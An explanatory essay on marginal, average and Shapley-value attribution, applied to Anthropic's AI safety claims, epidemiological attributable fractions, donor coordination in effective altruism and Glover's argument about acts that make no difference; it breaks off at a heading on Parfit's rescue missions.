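# Marginal and Average Attribution in Claims about AI Risk and Safety Impact

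## How do marginal and average attribution differ?

Attribution means stating how much of an outcome one contributor accounts for when several contributors produced it together. Economists do this when they ask what one more worker adds to a factory's output, epidemiologists when they ask how many cancers smoking causes, and charities when they report how many lives a donation saved. Marginal attribution subtracts the outcome without a contributor from the outcome with it. Average attribution divides the whole outcome among the contributors, and can give a very different figure from the same facts. The effect of all the contributors acting alike is a third quantity, which may differ from both.

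Claims about AI risk and safety depend on figures like these, but the people making them often don't say which figure they mean. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made claims of three common types.

One is a claim of uplift, the improvement at a task that access to an AI model gives over a stated alternative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a safety document released with them in June, states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" who want chemical or biological weapons. That claim doesn't name an alternative, but in one trial that Anthropic ran, seven chemists with doctorates had the model and three had only the internet, so the internet was the alternative. A chemist who could use a rival company's model instead would presumably gain less from Mythos 5. The executive summary of Anthropic's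 September *System Card* (2026) for the successor models also names no alternative when it describes a model that "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" to make a known weapon.

Another type is the race justification, which defends building a dangerous technology by arguing that others will build it anyway. In a passage that the Hacker News user kouteiheika reposted, Anthropic calls its strategy a calculated bet and argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. On that premise, the company's marginal contribution to the danger looks small, or even negative. Average attribution would still assign the company a share of whatever danger the industry creates. The premise itself might also be false if every lab that reasons this way stopped.

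Claims of credit for safety work have the same gap. In the June document, Anthropic judges that new classifiers, programs that detect and block risky biology requests, "significantly reduce the risks" of novel weapons compared with releasing Fable 5 without them. In the same paragraph, it judges the remaining risk to be low but "higher than for any previous model". These statements can both be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the previous model posed 1 unit of risk, and that the new one would pose 10 without safeguards and poses 3 with them. The safeguards remove 7 units, but the new model still poses 2 more than its predecessor. Neither difference shows whether Anthropic's work as a whole has made the world safer, which is a third comparison.

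### The terms

Let v(S) be the outcome when only the contributors in a set S act, and let N be the set of all n contributors. The baseline is the situation used as the comparison when measuring an effect. In the examples below, the baseline is that nobody acts, and its value is zero unless the example gives another. When the baseline is zero, the total effect is v(N). An average share is the total effect divided among the contributors, either equally, which gives v(N)/n, or by some measure of size, such as money spent.

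A marginal contribution is the difference in value between the world with one contributor and the world without it, holding a given set of other contributors fixed. Each contributor has one marginal contribution for every set of others who might already be present. Two of these come up often. The first-in contribution of contributor i is v({i}), what i achieves alone. The last-in contribution is v(N) − v(N without i), what i adds when everyone else is already present. "Counterfactual impact" usually means the last-in contribution. *Shapley values*, an essay on Nuño Sempere's website, defines counterfactual impact as the value of the world with an agent minus the value of the world without that agent.

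The collective effect is the difference a whole group makes by acting one way rather than another. If the alternative for a group G is to do nothing, the collective effect is v(N) − v(N without G). This is the last-in contribution when G has only one member, but for larger groups it need not equal the sum of the members' last-in contributions.

People want attribution figures for at least three purposes. Someone choosing an action needs their marginal contribution, the difference their action makes given what others will do, because that is all their choice can affect. People who can choose together need the collective effect of their actions. Someone assigning credit or blame looks back at an outcome and asks who brought it about. *Unraveling Causality*, a review of methods in epidemiology, makes much the same distinction between the counterfactual model of causation, which addresses the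 question "what if?", and the sufficient-cause model, which addresses "why does it happen?".

Reporting a total is a different task, because the entries should not overlap. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates health loss around the world, avoids overlap by assigning each unit of loss to a single cause. This is sensible for accounting but a poor guide to action. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* explains that removing one of the listed causes would cut health loss by exactly the listed amount only if the causes were independent, which they rarely are. Anthropic divides its documents in a similar way. Its Risk Reports cover the overall level of risk from all its models, and each System Card covers how a new model changes that assessment.

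### Four research teams

Suppose n equally good research teams work on one problem and together produce a value of 100 times the square root of n. The teams make the easiest discoveries first, so each new team adds less than the one before. One team produces 100, two produce 141, three produce 173 and four produce 200.

With four teams, the average share is 50. The first team added 100 when it arrived, the second 41, the third 32 and the fourth about 27. Because the teams are alike, closing any one of them would lose about 27, so that is the last-in contribution of every team, including the first. Each team could truthfully describe its contribution as about 27 (the loss if it closed), 50 (its average share) or 100 (what it would add if it were the first team).

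A funder who judges each new team by the average value per team wastes money. Suppose each team costs 30, in the same units as the value it produces. The third team adds 32, so it is worth funding, but the fourth adds only 27. The average across four teams is still 50, so a funder who compares the average with the cost keeps adding teams. The average stays above 30 through the eleventh team, when the programme produces 332 and costs 330. That leaves a surplus of 2, compared with 83 if the funder had stopped at three teams. The later teams looked worthwhile only because the earlier teams' findings raised the average.

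Now suppose n teams produce a value of n². This happens if every team uses the results of every team, including its own, and each use is worth 1. Four teams produce 16, an average of 4 each. The fourth team adds 7, because it uses four sets of results and the other three teams use its results. The average therefore understates what the latest team adds, whereas it overstates it when the value is 100√n.

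The marginal figure can also mislead in this second case. If each team costs 5, the fourth team seems worth keeping because it adds 7. Yet the four teams together produce only 16 and cost 20, so closing all of them would save a net 4, even though closing any one would lose a net 2. A funder deciding whether to have the programme at all needs to know the collective effect and whether the programme can grow, since six teams would produce 36 at a cost of 30.

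| Value of n teams | Total at n = 4 | Average share | First-in | Last-in | Sum of the four last-in contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100√n | 200 | 50 | 100 | 26.8 | 107.2 |
| 50n | 200 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| n² | 16 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 28 |

Economists classify these cases by returns to scale, or how output changes when all inputs grow in the same proportion. When the number of teams doubles, 100√n less than doubles (decreasing returns), 50n doubles (constant returns) and n² quadruples (increasing returns). The last-in contributions in the table add up to the total only with constant returns.

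A theorem of Euler's gives the general condition. Let output f depend on the amounts x₁, …, xₖ of several inputs, and suppose that multiplying every input by t multiplies output by t to the power r. Differentiating both sides with respect to t, and then setting t equal to 1, gives

x₁·∂f/∂x₁ + … + xₖ·∂f/∂xₖ = r·f.

The left side is the sum one gets by crediting every unit of every input with its marginal product, the extra output from a little more of that input. With constant returns r is 1, and the credits use up the output exactly. For 100√n, r is one half and the credits cover only half the output. For n², r is 2 and they come to twice the output. (The table shows 107 and 28 instead of 100 and 32 because a whole team is not a very small unit.)

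Euler's theorem covers small units, but claims about AI usually concern whole companies or whole models. Suppose output equals the square root of the product of machines and researchers, which has constant returns. Four machines and nine researchers then produce 6. A marginal machine adds 0.75 and a marginal researcher adds one third, so the machines and the researchers are each credited with 3, and the credits sum to total output, as the theorem requires. But removing either all the machines or all the researchers reduces output to zero, so each group as a whole has a last-in contribution of 6, and these sum to 12. The last-in contributions of whole groups are guaranteed to sum to total output only if each group adds the same amount whatever the others do.

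### Complements and substitutes

The machines and the researchers are complements, meaning they are worth more together than apart. In the extreme case, two contributors produce 100 together and nothing separately. Removing either one reduces the outcome to 0, so each has a last-in contribution of 100. Both figures are correct, but they sum to 200, twice what was produced. A donor who funds both and concludes from their reports that the money bought 200 is double counting, or adding up claims that include the same effect more than once.

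Substitutes can stand in for each other. If either of two contributors would produce the full 100 alone, and the two together also produce 100, each has a last-in contribution of 0 and a first-in contribution of 100. The last-in figures now leave the whole outcome unclaimed. Dividing by the number of contributors does not repair them, as half of zero is still zero. (The Shapley value, a contributor's marginal contribution averaged over every order of joining, gives 50 to each contributor in both of these extreme cases.)

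*Shapley values* uses complements to argue that people should stop maximising their own counterfactual impact. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that yields 15 units of value, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that yields 10. Each has a marginal contribution of 15 if they fund the joint project and only 10 if they fund the separate ones, even though the separate projects yield more in total (20 rather than 15). In a larger version, twenty people can either complete a project worth 100 that needs all of them, or each produce 10 alone, for a total of 200. According to the essay, people who maximise their own counterfactual impact would choose the joint project in both versions.

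This is too quick, because marginal reasoning gives Alice the right answer whichever project Bob funds. If Bob pays into the joint project, Alice does the most good by paying in too, since the total is then 15, rather than the 10 that would result if she went elsewhere and the joint project failed. If Bob funds a small project, she does the most good by funding the other one, which makes the total 20 rather than 10. The problem is that both arrangements are stable, and neither Alice nor Bob can move from the worse one to the better one alone. To do that, they have to decide together and compare their collective effects, 15 and 20.

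### When several causes are each enough

When two full substitutes both act, the outcome is overdetermined, meaning that several causes are each enough to produce it and removing any one changes nothing. *Shapley values* gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Either would have invented it without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. The essay also imagines ten people who each replicate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and put it online. The first release does all the damage, which totals 10 million units. Each person's last-in contribution is zero because the other nine would have caused the same damage anyway, yet the ten together cause all 10 million units. Whether this excuses any of them is a separate ethical question.

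Timing complicates these cases. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) distinguishes overdetermination in the strict sense, where two sets of causes are complete at the same moment, from pre-emption, where one is complete first. In the GPT-2 example, the first person to publish pre-empts the rest. That person caused the damage, but it would have happened a little later without them. A marginal figure based only on the final state omits this difference in timing, while one that accounts for it would attribute to the first publisher the harm done before someone else would have published.

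Gatto and Campbell write about disease, and epidemiologists have had to think harder than most about joint causes, since almost every illness has several. Their standard measure is the attributable fraction. As Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, sets it out, the fraction is

(P(D) − P(D | not exposed)) / P(D),

where P(D) is the probability of disease in the whole population and P(D | not exposed) is the probability among people without the exposure. If the exposure really is a cause, this is a last-in contribution, expressed as a share of the total. Levine distinguishes two readings of it. On one, the fraction is the part of the disease that the exposure explains. On the other, it is the part that would disappear if the exposure did. She finds the explanatory reading hard to defend, and accepts the preventive reading only where someone can name an intervention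 that would lower the risk and change nothing else. Obesity is her example. A campaign that got people to eat differently and move more would affect mortality in one way, and mass liposuction in quite another, so "deaths due to obesity" has no definite value until someone states how the obesity is to go away.

The explanatory reading fails because of how causes combine. In a model that Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976, a sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease, and each condition in the set is a component cause. If any component is missing, that set does not produce the disease. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) illustrates this with yellow shanks, a trait that certain strains of fowl develop when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees only one strain turn yellow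 and calls the trait genetic. A farmer who owns only the susceptible strain, and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white corn, calls it environmental. Each farmer has measured the effect of the factor that varied on that farm. The trait requires both the genes and the corn, so there is no reasonable way to divide it between them.

Their numerical example uses hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. The rates per 100,000 person-years are 1 case for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. Among people who do both, smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75%, since without it their rate would be 3. Drinking accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%, since without it their rate would be 4. The two fractions add up to 142%.

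If neither habit ever prevents a cancer and no case is overdetermined, the 12 cases break down into 1 that would have happened anyway, 2 that need only drinking, 3 that need only smoking and 6 that need both. Those 6 count among the cases that would be gone without smoking and also among those that would be gone without drinking. Both counts are correct, but their sum is not the effect of removing both habits, because it includes the 6 cases twice. Removing both would prevent 11 of the 12 cases, or 92%.

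In the 1970s a paper from the US National Institutes of Health proposed that occupational exposures cause as much as 40% of cancer. Scientists who disagreed subtracted the shares caused by smoking, diet and alcohol, and argued that this left far less than 40% for work. Rothman and Greenland call this argument fallacious because it assumes that each case has only one cause. A case can have many component causes and counts towards the fraction for each, so the sum of the fractions "has no upper limit". The 40% estimate may well have been too high, but subtracting the shares of other causes could not show that.

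A famous 1981 table by Richard Doll and Richard Peto encouraged the habit. It estimated the proportion of US cancer deaths due to tobacco (30%), diet (35%) and other factors. Doll and Peto warned readers against adding the entries. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, adds up their best estimates and gets 97%, which looks like a nearly complete account of cancer. When Peto republished the table in 1985 with almost the same entries, he gave the total as "200 or more" and said the earlier sum of about 100 was a coincidence.

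Krieger's further claim that if different causes produce an outcome, their fractions must sum to more than 100% is too strong. It holds for causes that need one another, but overdetermination lowers the sum, which is zero for full substitutes. Gatto and Campbell show how common overdetermination can be. In their example, an exposure causes disease together with one further component, and two other components cause the same disease without the exposure. If 40% of people have each of the three components, independently, then 6.4% of exposed people acquire both complete mechanisms. If one of the two unrelated components rises to 60%, the figure becomes 9.6%. If the two mechanisms share a component, so that only two further components matter, it is 16%. The exposure may well have made these people ill at the time they fell ill, but they would have been ill by the end of the study without it.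 An attributable fraction that compares only who is ill at the end leaves them out, and if there are enough of them, a real cause can appear to have no effect.

Causes can interact even when their contributions sum to exactly 100%. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) describes a hypothetical cohort of two people and two exposures. One person falls ill after either exposure, and the other only after both. Each exposure alone makes one person ill, and the two together make both people ill, so the effects seem to add. Removing either exposure from the pair prevents one case, so the last-in contributions also sum to the total. The exposures are substitutes for the first person and complements for the second, and the two interactions cancel out in the totals.

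Epidemiologists who need entries that add up have found ways to get them. One is to count mechanisms instead of exposures. The 12 cancers above divide without overlap into background, drinking only, smoking only and both, and *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* estimates weights for such classes that sum to 100%. However, the cases in the "both" class can't be assigned to either habit alone. Another way is to remove the exposures one after the other, which is the idea behind the measure that *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* examines. Removing smoking first lowers the rate from 12 to 3, which accounts for 75% of the cases. Removing drinking next lowers it from 3 to 1, another 17%, for a total of 92%, the correct joint figure. In the opposite order, drinking gets 67% and smoking 25%, which also total 92%. Smoking's share is three times as large in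 one order as in the other, and there is no biological reason to prefer either order.

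## Can a joint result be divided into shares that add up?

We can avoid choosing an order by averaging the results from both. In the cancer example, removing smoking prevents 9 cases if it is removed first and 3 if it is removed after drinking, an average of 6. Removing drinking prevents 8 cases if it is removed first and 2 if it is removed after smoking, an average of 5. These averages, called Shapley values, sum to 11, the correct joint figure. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the method in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953).

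Shapley wanted to know what it is worth to someone to take part in a game, which for game theorists means any situation whose result depends on several people's choices. "The possibility of evaluating games is therefore of critical importance," he wrote, in a passage that Pai quotes in *Fair Shares in Cooperation*. He wasn't trying to assign credit, so people who use Shapley values to divide credit for a past result are using them for a different purpose.

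In the notation of the previous section, v(S) is the outcome when only the contributors in S act. Game theorists call the contributors players and each set of them a coalition. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The last bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S are already present when i arrives, if all n! orders of arrival are equally likely. (The members of S can arrive before i in |S|! orders, and the remaining players can arrive after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders.)

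### A research group and two funders

Suppose a research group R needs funding from either F or G to produce a result worth 100. The funders produce nothing without R, and a second funder adds nothing. With all three in place, removing R loses 100 and removing either funder loses nothing, so the last-in contributions are 100 for R and 0 for each funder. These happen to add up to the total, but they give the funders no credit even though the project needed one of them.

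Three players can arrive in six orders. In four of them R arrives after at least one funder, so R's arrival completes the project. In the order R, F, G the project starts when F arrives, and in the order R, G, F it starts when G does. R's Shapley value is therefore four sixths of 100, or 66.7, and each funder's is one sixth, or 16.7. Sempere's essay *Shapley values* has a hiring example with the same structure, in which an organisation has one post and two idle applicants who could fill it equally well. The organisation gets 66.7 and each applicant 16.7. With k applicants the organisation gets k/(k + 1) of the value, so its share grows as the applicants become easier to replace. (The essay's figures for seven applicants, 85.71 and 2.38, are really those for six.)

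### Why this rule and not another

Shapley showed that his formula follows from a few conditions, or axioms, on how to divide a total.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N), the value that all the players produce together.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get equal shares.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
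- Additivity: if the same players play two games, each player's share of the combined game is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

His uniqueness theorem, as Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham state it in *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides, is that only one rule satisfies all of these conditions, and it is the formula above. (Shapley listed three axioms, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*, because his version of efficiency already gives null players nothing.)

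The funding example shows how the proof works. Consider first a simpler project, which is worth 100 if R and F both take part and nothing otherwise. G is a null player and gets 0. R and F are symmetric, so by efficiency they get 50 each. In the same way, a project that needs R and G gives those two 50 each, and a project that needs all three gives each of them 33.3. Adding the original game to the project that needs all three produces a game in which R and one funder produce 100 and all three players produce 200. Adding the project that needs R and F to the project that needs R and G produces the same game. By additivity, R's share of the original game plus 33.3 must equal 50 + 50, so R's share is 66.7. Each funder's share plus 33.3 must equal 50, so it is 16.7. Any game breaks down into simple projects of this kind in only one way, so the axioms determine every player's share.

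Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms need to hold only for games built from the subgames of the game in question. A subgame is the game that a smaller coalition would play among its own members. This result partly answers an objection that someone with one project to divide might raise to axioms about every conceivable game.

The theorem does not show that a fair-minded person must accept the axioms, and anyone who gives one up can defend a different rule.

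| Rule | R | F | G | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-in contribution | 100 | 0 | 0 | Efficiency (in other games) |
| Contribution in the fixed order R, F, G | 0 | 100 | 0 | Symmetry |
| Equal shares for everyone on the list | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | Null player (if the list includes a bystander) |
| Equal shares for everyone who adds something to some coalition | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | Additivity |
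| Shapley value | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | None |

Many people would think it fair to give equal shares to everyone who adds something. Only additivity rules this out, and additivity seems more like a bookkeeping convenience than a principle of fairness.

### Who counts as a player

If F and G merge into one foundation, the project has two players and needs both. R's share falls from 66.7 to 50, and the funders' combined share rises from 33.3 to 50. If the funders stay separate but R consists of two people who are both indispensable, each person gets 41.7, for a total of 83.3. The research group's share can be 50, 66.7 or 83.3 for the same work and the same money.

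Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, lists this among the method's defects. He wants a rule with what he calls "irrelevance of cabals", under which a group's share is the sum of its members' shares however they organise themselves. In one of his puzzles, one organisation pulls puppies out of a pond and another dries them. Both are necessary, and they save 30 puppies, so each gets 15. If the drying organisation then splits in two, with the new organisation supplying the towels, each of the three gets 10, and the drying side's total rises from 15 to 20. Sempere concludes that Shapley values reward groups for splitting up. That holds for complements like these, but F and G are substitutes, and they gain by merging.

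No rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry can avoid the problem, because those two axioms alone fix the puppy shares at 15 each before the split and 10 each after it. According to Sempere, the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power, does have the property he wants. It averages a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other players, weighting each coalition equally. In the funding example, it gives two separate funders 25 each and a merged funder 50, so merging gains them nothing. But when the funders are separate it gives R 75, so the three shares add up to 125 instead of 100.

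Cost-effectiveness figures also depend on how the players are counted. *Shapley values* describes a state of 10 million people whose government spends $60 million to vaccinate 30% of them, and a charity that spends $100,000 on reminders and raises the rate to 35%. If the government counts as one player, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000, at $2.20 each. The charity looks cheaper than the government in both cases, but dividing the government into agencies raises the charity's cost per vaccination more than fivefold.

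The values also don't depend on how much each player contributes. In another of Sempere's examples, a project needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. In one version, Peter Parasite telephones Anna Altruist about the project, and she supplies all the money and time. In the other, Pamela Philanthropist makes the call, but she also pays half the money and works half the hours. If Anna would never have known about the project otherwise, Peter and Pamela each get half the credit in their own version. By the end of the sequel, Sempere says he is less enthusiastic about the values, and he warns against using one number to coordinate, reward, punish and divide spoils.

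Prizes may suit the method better, since an organiser has to split a fixed sum among a known list of people. Sempere suggests paying forecasters this way because some ordinary scoring rules let a forecaster gain by misleading the others. When he rescored an earlier forecasting experiment with an approximation to the Shapley value, the ranking changed, and one participant who had done badly despite a strong record elsewhere would have done much better.

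### Should the funders stay?

Now suppose F and G could each produce 10 by funding something else. The total is 100 if both stay with R, 110 if one leaves, and 20 if both leave, because R's project then fails.

In *Shapley values*, Sempere claims that if everyone maximises their own Shapley value per dollar, the group will get the most from its money. His informal proof treats each dollar as an agent and funds the projects with the highest value per dollar first. The funding example is a counterexample. Each funder compares its share of R's project, 16.7, with the 10 it could produce elsewhere, and stays, so the total is 100 when it could have been 110 if one had left. F's share is positive only because the average includes an order in which F arrives before G, and that order is irrelevant once F knows that G is there.

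Marginal reasoning can do much worse. If each funder assumes that the other will stay, each calculates that its own contribution is zero and leaves for the alternative worth 10, so the total falls to 20. Each funder's arithmetic is correct, but its assumption is false because the other funder reasons the same way and also leaves.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that the game should have included the outside options. Each coalition's value would then be the most it could produce with its members placed as well as possible. Either funder alone is worth 10, the two funders together 20, R with one funder 100, and all three 110. The Shapley values become 60 for R and 25 for each funder, which sum to 110. But whoever enters 110 for the full group has already worked out that one funder should leave, and the shares don't show which one. Sempere similarly repairs a rescue case from the philosopher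 Derek Parfit by having readers enter the total number of lives saved under each plan.

In the Shapley formula, the value of the full group enters every player's share with a weight of 1/n. If two plans differ only in what the full group produces, the plan with the larger total therefore gives every player a larger share. This is why the repair works, but it also makes the division unnecessary, because a player could compare the totals directly.

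The funders need a better estimate of each other's behaviour. Suppose F thinks G will stay with probability p. If F stays, it rescues the project whenever G leaves, which is worth 100 × (1 − p) on average. F should therefore stay if p is below 0.9 and leave if it is above. When the funders can't communicate and reason alike, the only consistent outcome is for each to stay with probability 0.9. The expected total is then 101, far better than 20 but only slightly better than the 100 they would get if both stayed. If they agree on who leaves, they get 110. Better estimates therefore make the worst result unlikely, but reaching the best one takes an agreement, and the funders can make that agreement without considering credit.

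Earlier commitments also change the calculation. In a comment that Sempere reprints in the sequel, the philosopher Toby Ord discussed the example of Alice and Bob, who can fund one project jointly or two separately. If Bob has already paid into the joint project, Alice can add 15 by joining him or 10 by going elsewhere. Her Shapley value for joining is only 7.5, so if she simply picks the option with the higher Shapley value, she goes elsewhere and the outcome is worse. Ord suggested counting only people whose decisions are still open as players.

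Sempere answered that this policy invites manipulation. If Alice always tops up whatever others have started, Bob can commit early to his favourite cause and pull her money away from better ones. The danger is real, but it comes from how Bob responds to Alice's policy. If topping up this year leads to ten badly chosen appeals next year, Alice should count those appeals as effects of topping up, which she can do without dividing the 15.

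### GiveWell's dilemma

Donors with different aims have a harder problem. A 2014 post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"*, describes one case. GiveWell thought that SCI, a deworming charity, could make good use of up to $6.3 million that season. A donor who planned to give SCI $1 million put the limit at $8.3 million. If GiveWell took the gift into account, it would recommend that other donors give $1 million less, and SCI would end up with about $6.3 million, as if the donor had given nothing. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would have had about $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between those two totals, and the donor agreed.

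Sempere's proposal is to divide the gains from cooperation equally. For two players A and B the Shapley value of A reduces to

φ_A = v(A) + ½ · [ v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) ],

so each player keeps what it could achieve alone and gets half the surplus. His first essay applies this to the Against Malaria Foundation, which spends $1 million on bednets and thereby attracts $400,000 from the Gates Foundation. The Gates money would otherwise have done half as much good. Measured in dollars' worth of nets, the malaria charity alone is worth 1 million, Gates alone 200,000 and the two together 1.4 million. The surplus is 200,000, so the shares are 1.1 million and 300,000. The last-in contributions are 1.2 million and 400,000, which count the surplus twice.

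In the SCI case, if the donor had no other good use for the money, Sempere's rule gives the same answer as GiveWell's midpoint. Half of the $1 million adds to SCI's total, and the other half in effect goes to whatever GiveWell prefers, which Sempere takes to be GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. If the donor did have a good alternative, the midpoint gave the donor too little credit. Sempere also derives the even split from a market in certificates of impact, tradable claims to the credit for a donation. He concedes that this market would reach much the same outcome if the certificates recorded counterfactual impact.

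That concession suggests that the choice of credit rule had little influence on the compromise. GiveWell's more practical reason was that using the donor's information in full would discourage the donor from sharing plans in future. This is a good prediction about behaviour, and it also explains why GiveWell had the foundation Good Ventures announce its large grants before the giving season. Waiting to fill the gaps would have made individual donors' choices of charity almost meaningless.

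Still, the prediction doesn't single out $6.8 million. A reader, David Barry, offered four formulas that gave more weight to whoever was moving more money, and their targets ranged from $6.52 million to $6.77 million. GiveWell and the donor wanted different things, so they had no shared total to maximise and had to bargain. Dividing the surplus equally is a reasonable convention for such bargaining. Another reader, Michelle Hutchinson, pointed out that two donors who trusted each other's judgement wouldn't mind which of them funded the charity, as long as the rest of the money went to the next best cause.

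### Cooperative credit

In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* (2023), David Manheim argues that counting only counterfactual impact makes donors worse partners. He criticizes effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Its members say that a $5,000 donation for bednets saves a life, but the nets also depend on officials who collect malaria data, local groups that distribute them and families who hang them up. Manheim thinks donors who claim full credit for saving the life overstate their role and treat everyone else as passive. He also objects to the idea that it is always better for outsiders to spend their money first. He notes that GiveWell discounts its own grants if they lead large funders such as the Global Fund to give less, which he sees as treating possible partners as adversaries.

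Manheim's main example is the race for a Covid-19 vaccine. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success. Each team then has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. Those chances sum to 37.5%, yet the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. He argues that investors who valued each team at 12.5% would put too little into vaccines.

A commenter, tobycrisford, replied that 12.5% is the right figure for a team only if it knows the other two will go ahead, not if the others are still deciding. In his example a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. The total expected net value is 2 with one or two teams and 1 with three, so the teams should talk and agree that only one or two of them will try. With three possible teams, each has a Shapley value of one third after costs (another commenter, Vasco Grilo, corrected the calculation). That is above zero,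 so all three go ahead and the total is 1. If each team instead assumes the other two will go ahead, its contribution is worth 1 and costs 2, so all three drop out and no vaccine is made. Both failures also occur in the case of R, F and G.

MichaelStJules, another commenter, argued that because everyone's Shapley values sum to the total, people who want the largest total can aim at it directly. People who each maximise their own Shapley value may do redundant work to get a share. He advised them to "just model counterfactuals better", and noted that Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps found new charities, already estimates what outside money would have done if its charities had not raised it. The same approach works for the Global Fund. If a GiveWell grant leads the Fund to spend less on nets, the grant buys fewer extra nets than it seems to, but whatever the Fund buys with the money it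 saved also counts as an effect of the grant.

Manheim conceded that Shapley values were the wrong tool and edited his post. He did not accept the advice, which he said amounts to telling people to "get the correct answer". He has a point when several funders are all trying to predict one another, because more careful forecasting leaves F and G at 101, while an agreement would get them 110. But the remedy has to be the agreement. More modest claims about who saved a life may well make partners easier to work with, which is a good reason for a charity to make them, but it can't use them to decide where its next grant should go.

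### Too many hypothetical coalitions

Calculating the shares requires knowing what every coalition would have produced. Three players can form eight coalitions, counting the empty one, and twenty can form more than a million. Almost none of these coalitions exist, so evaluators would have to estimate their results.

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, think this makes the method fail for a large class of charities. They object that charity evaluators look at what past donations achieved and assume the next dollar will do about as well. That assumption works for bednets, where one more net does roughly what the last one did, but it fails when benefits are discontinuous, or "lumpy". For example, two farmers can move a heavy rock that neither can move alone. An employer who sees that the first farmer moves nothing, and expects the same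 of the second, will hire neither.

Their serious cases are harmful customs such as footbinding and female genital mutilation. As long as almost every family follows the custom, a family that stops damages its daughters' chances of marriage. Once enough families stop, following the custom no longer improves those chances, and the remaining families give it up quickly. Footbinding lasted about a thousand years in China and then disappeared within a generation. A campaign that persuades families one by one may therefore achieve nothing, or even do harm, until it reaches the tipping point. An evaluator who looks only at past returns will give a low rating to every campaign that hasn't reached it yet, including those about to succeed.

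Côté and Steuwer accept that the Shapley value would solve the problem in principle, as it does for the two farmers, who get half each. But in practice nobody knows where the tipping point is, because there is little evidence from similar campaigns and attitudes differ from place to place. Côté and Steuwer make an exception for projects like a water treatment plant, whose fixed costs engineers can estimate in advance.

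Their argument is sound when the contributors differ, but incomplete when they are alike. Suppose 1,000 identical families would together gain 1,000 units if the custom ended. By symmetry and efficiency, each family's Shapley value is 1 unit whether the tipping point is 150 families or 600, so an evaluator can calculate the shares without knowing the tipping point. But the shares don't help a donor decide whether to fund a campaign that can persuade 200 families. The campaign will end the custom if the tipping point is 150, but will leave those 200 families worse off than before if it is 600. The donor needs to know how many families have already stopped and how many more it would take, which no division of the 1,000 units shows.

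## Is an act excused if it makes no difference by itself?

A family that binds its daughter's feet can point out that the custom would survive whatever that family did. People offer much the same excuse for polluting, for not voting, and for taking a job in a weapons laboratory that someone else would otherwise take. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". The excuse rests on a short argument:

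1. An act is wrong because of its consequences only if the outcome is worse than it would have been without the act.
2. The outcome would have been just as bad without my act.
3. Therefore my act is not wrong because of its consequences.

The argument judges an act by its last-in contribution. When an outcome is overdetermined, everyone involved can use the argument, so nobody acts wrongly even if the group causes a disaster. (An act might still be wrong for another reason, such as violating someone's rights.)

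Glover accepted premise 1. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, he thought that an act with no effect isn't wrong, but that people often misjudge whether their acts have effects. He called one such error a size illusion. A donor correctly sees that her gift will make no significant difference to a famine, then wrongly concludes that it will make no significant difference to anyone, when it may save a life.

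His best-known example concerns tiny effects. A hundred villagers sit down to lunch with 100 beans each, and a hundred bandits arrive and eat one plateful each. The next week the bandits return, and each takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but no villager could notice the loss of one bean, and the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

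Glover's answer is the principle of divisibility. When many contributions, each too small to notice, add up to a harm, each counts as a fraction of that harm rather than as zero. A bean is a hundredth of a lunch, so a bandit who takes 100 beans has taken one lunch, as he did the week before. This is an average share, and it works because beans add up. If one bandit had stayed at home, the villagers would have had 100 more beans however many other bandits came, so his last-in contribution is also one lunch. The principle does not extend to what Glover called absolute thresholds, such as the majority a candidate needs to win, because votes beyond the threshold do not change the result.

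He was less impressed by the question "what if everyone did that?", because the answer depends on how one describes the act. It would be a disaster if everyone lied, but it might not be if everyone lied to prevent murders.

### Parfit's rescue missions

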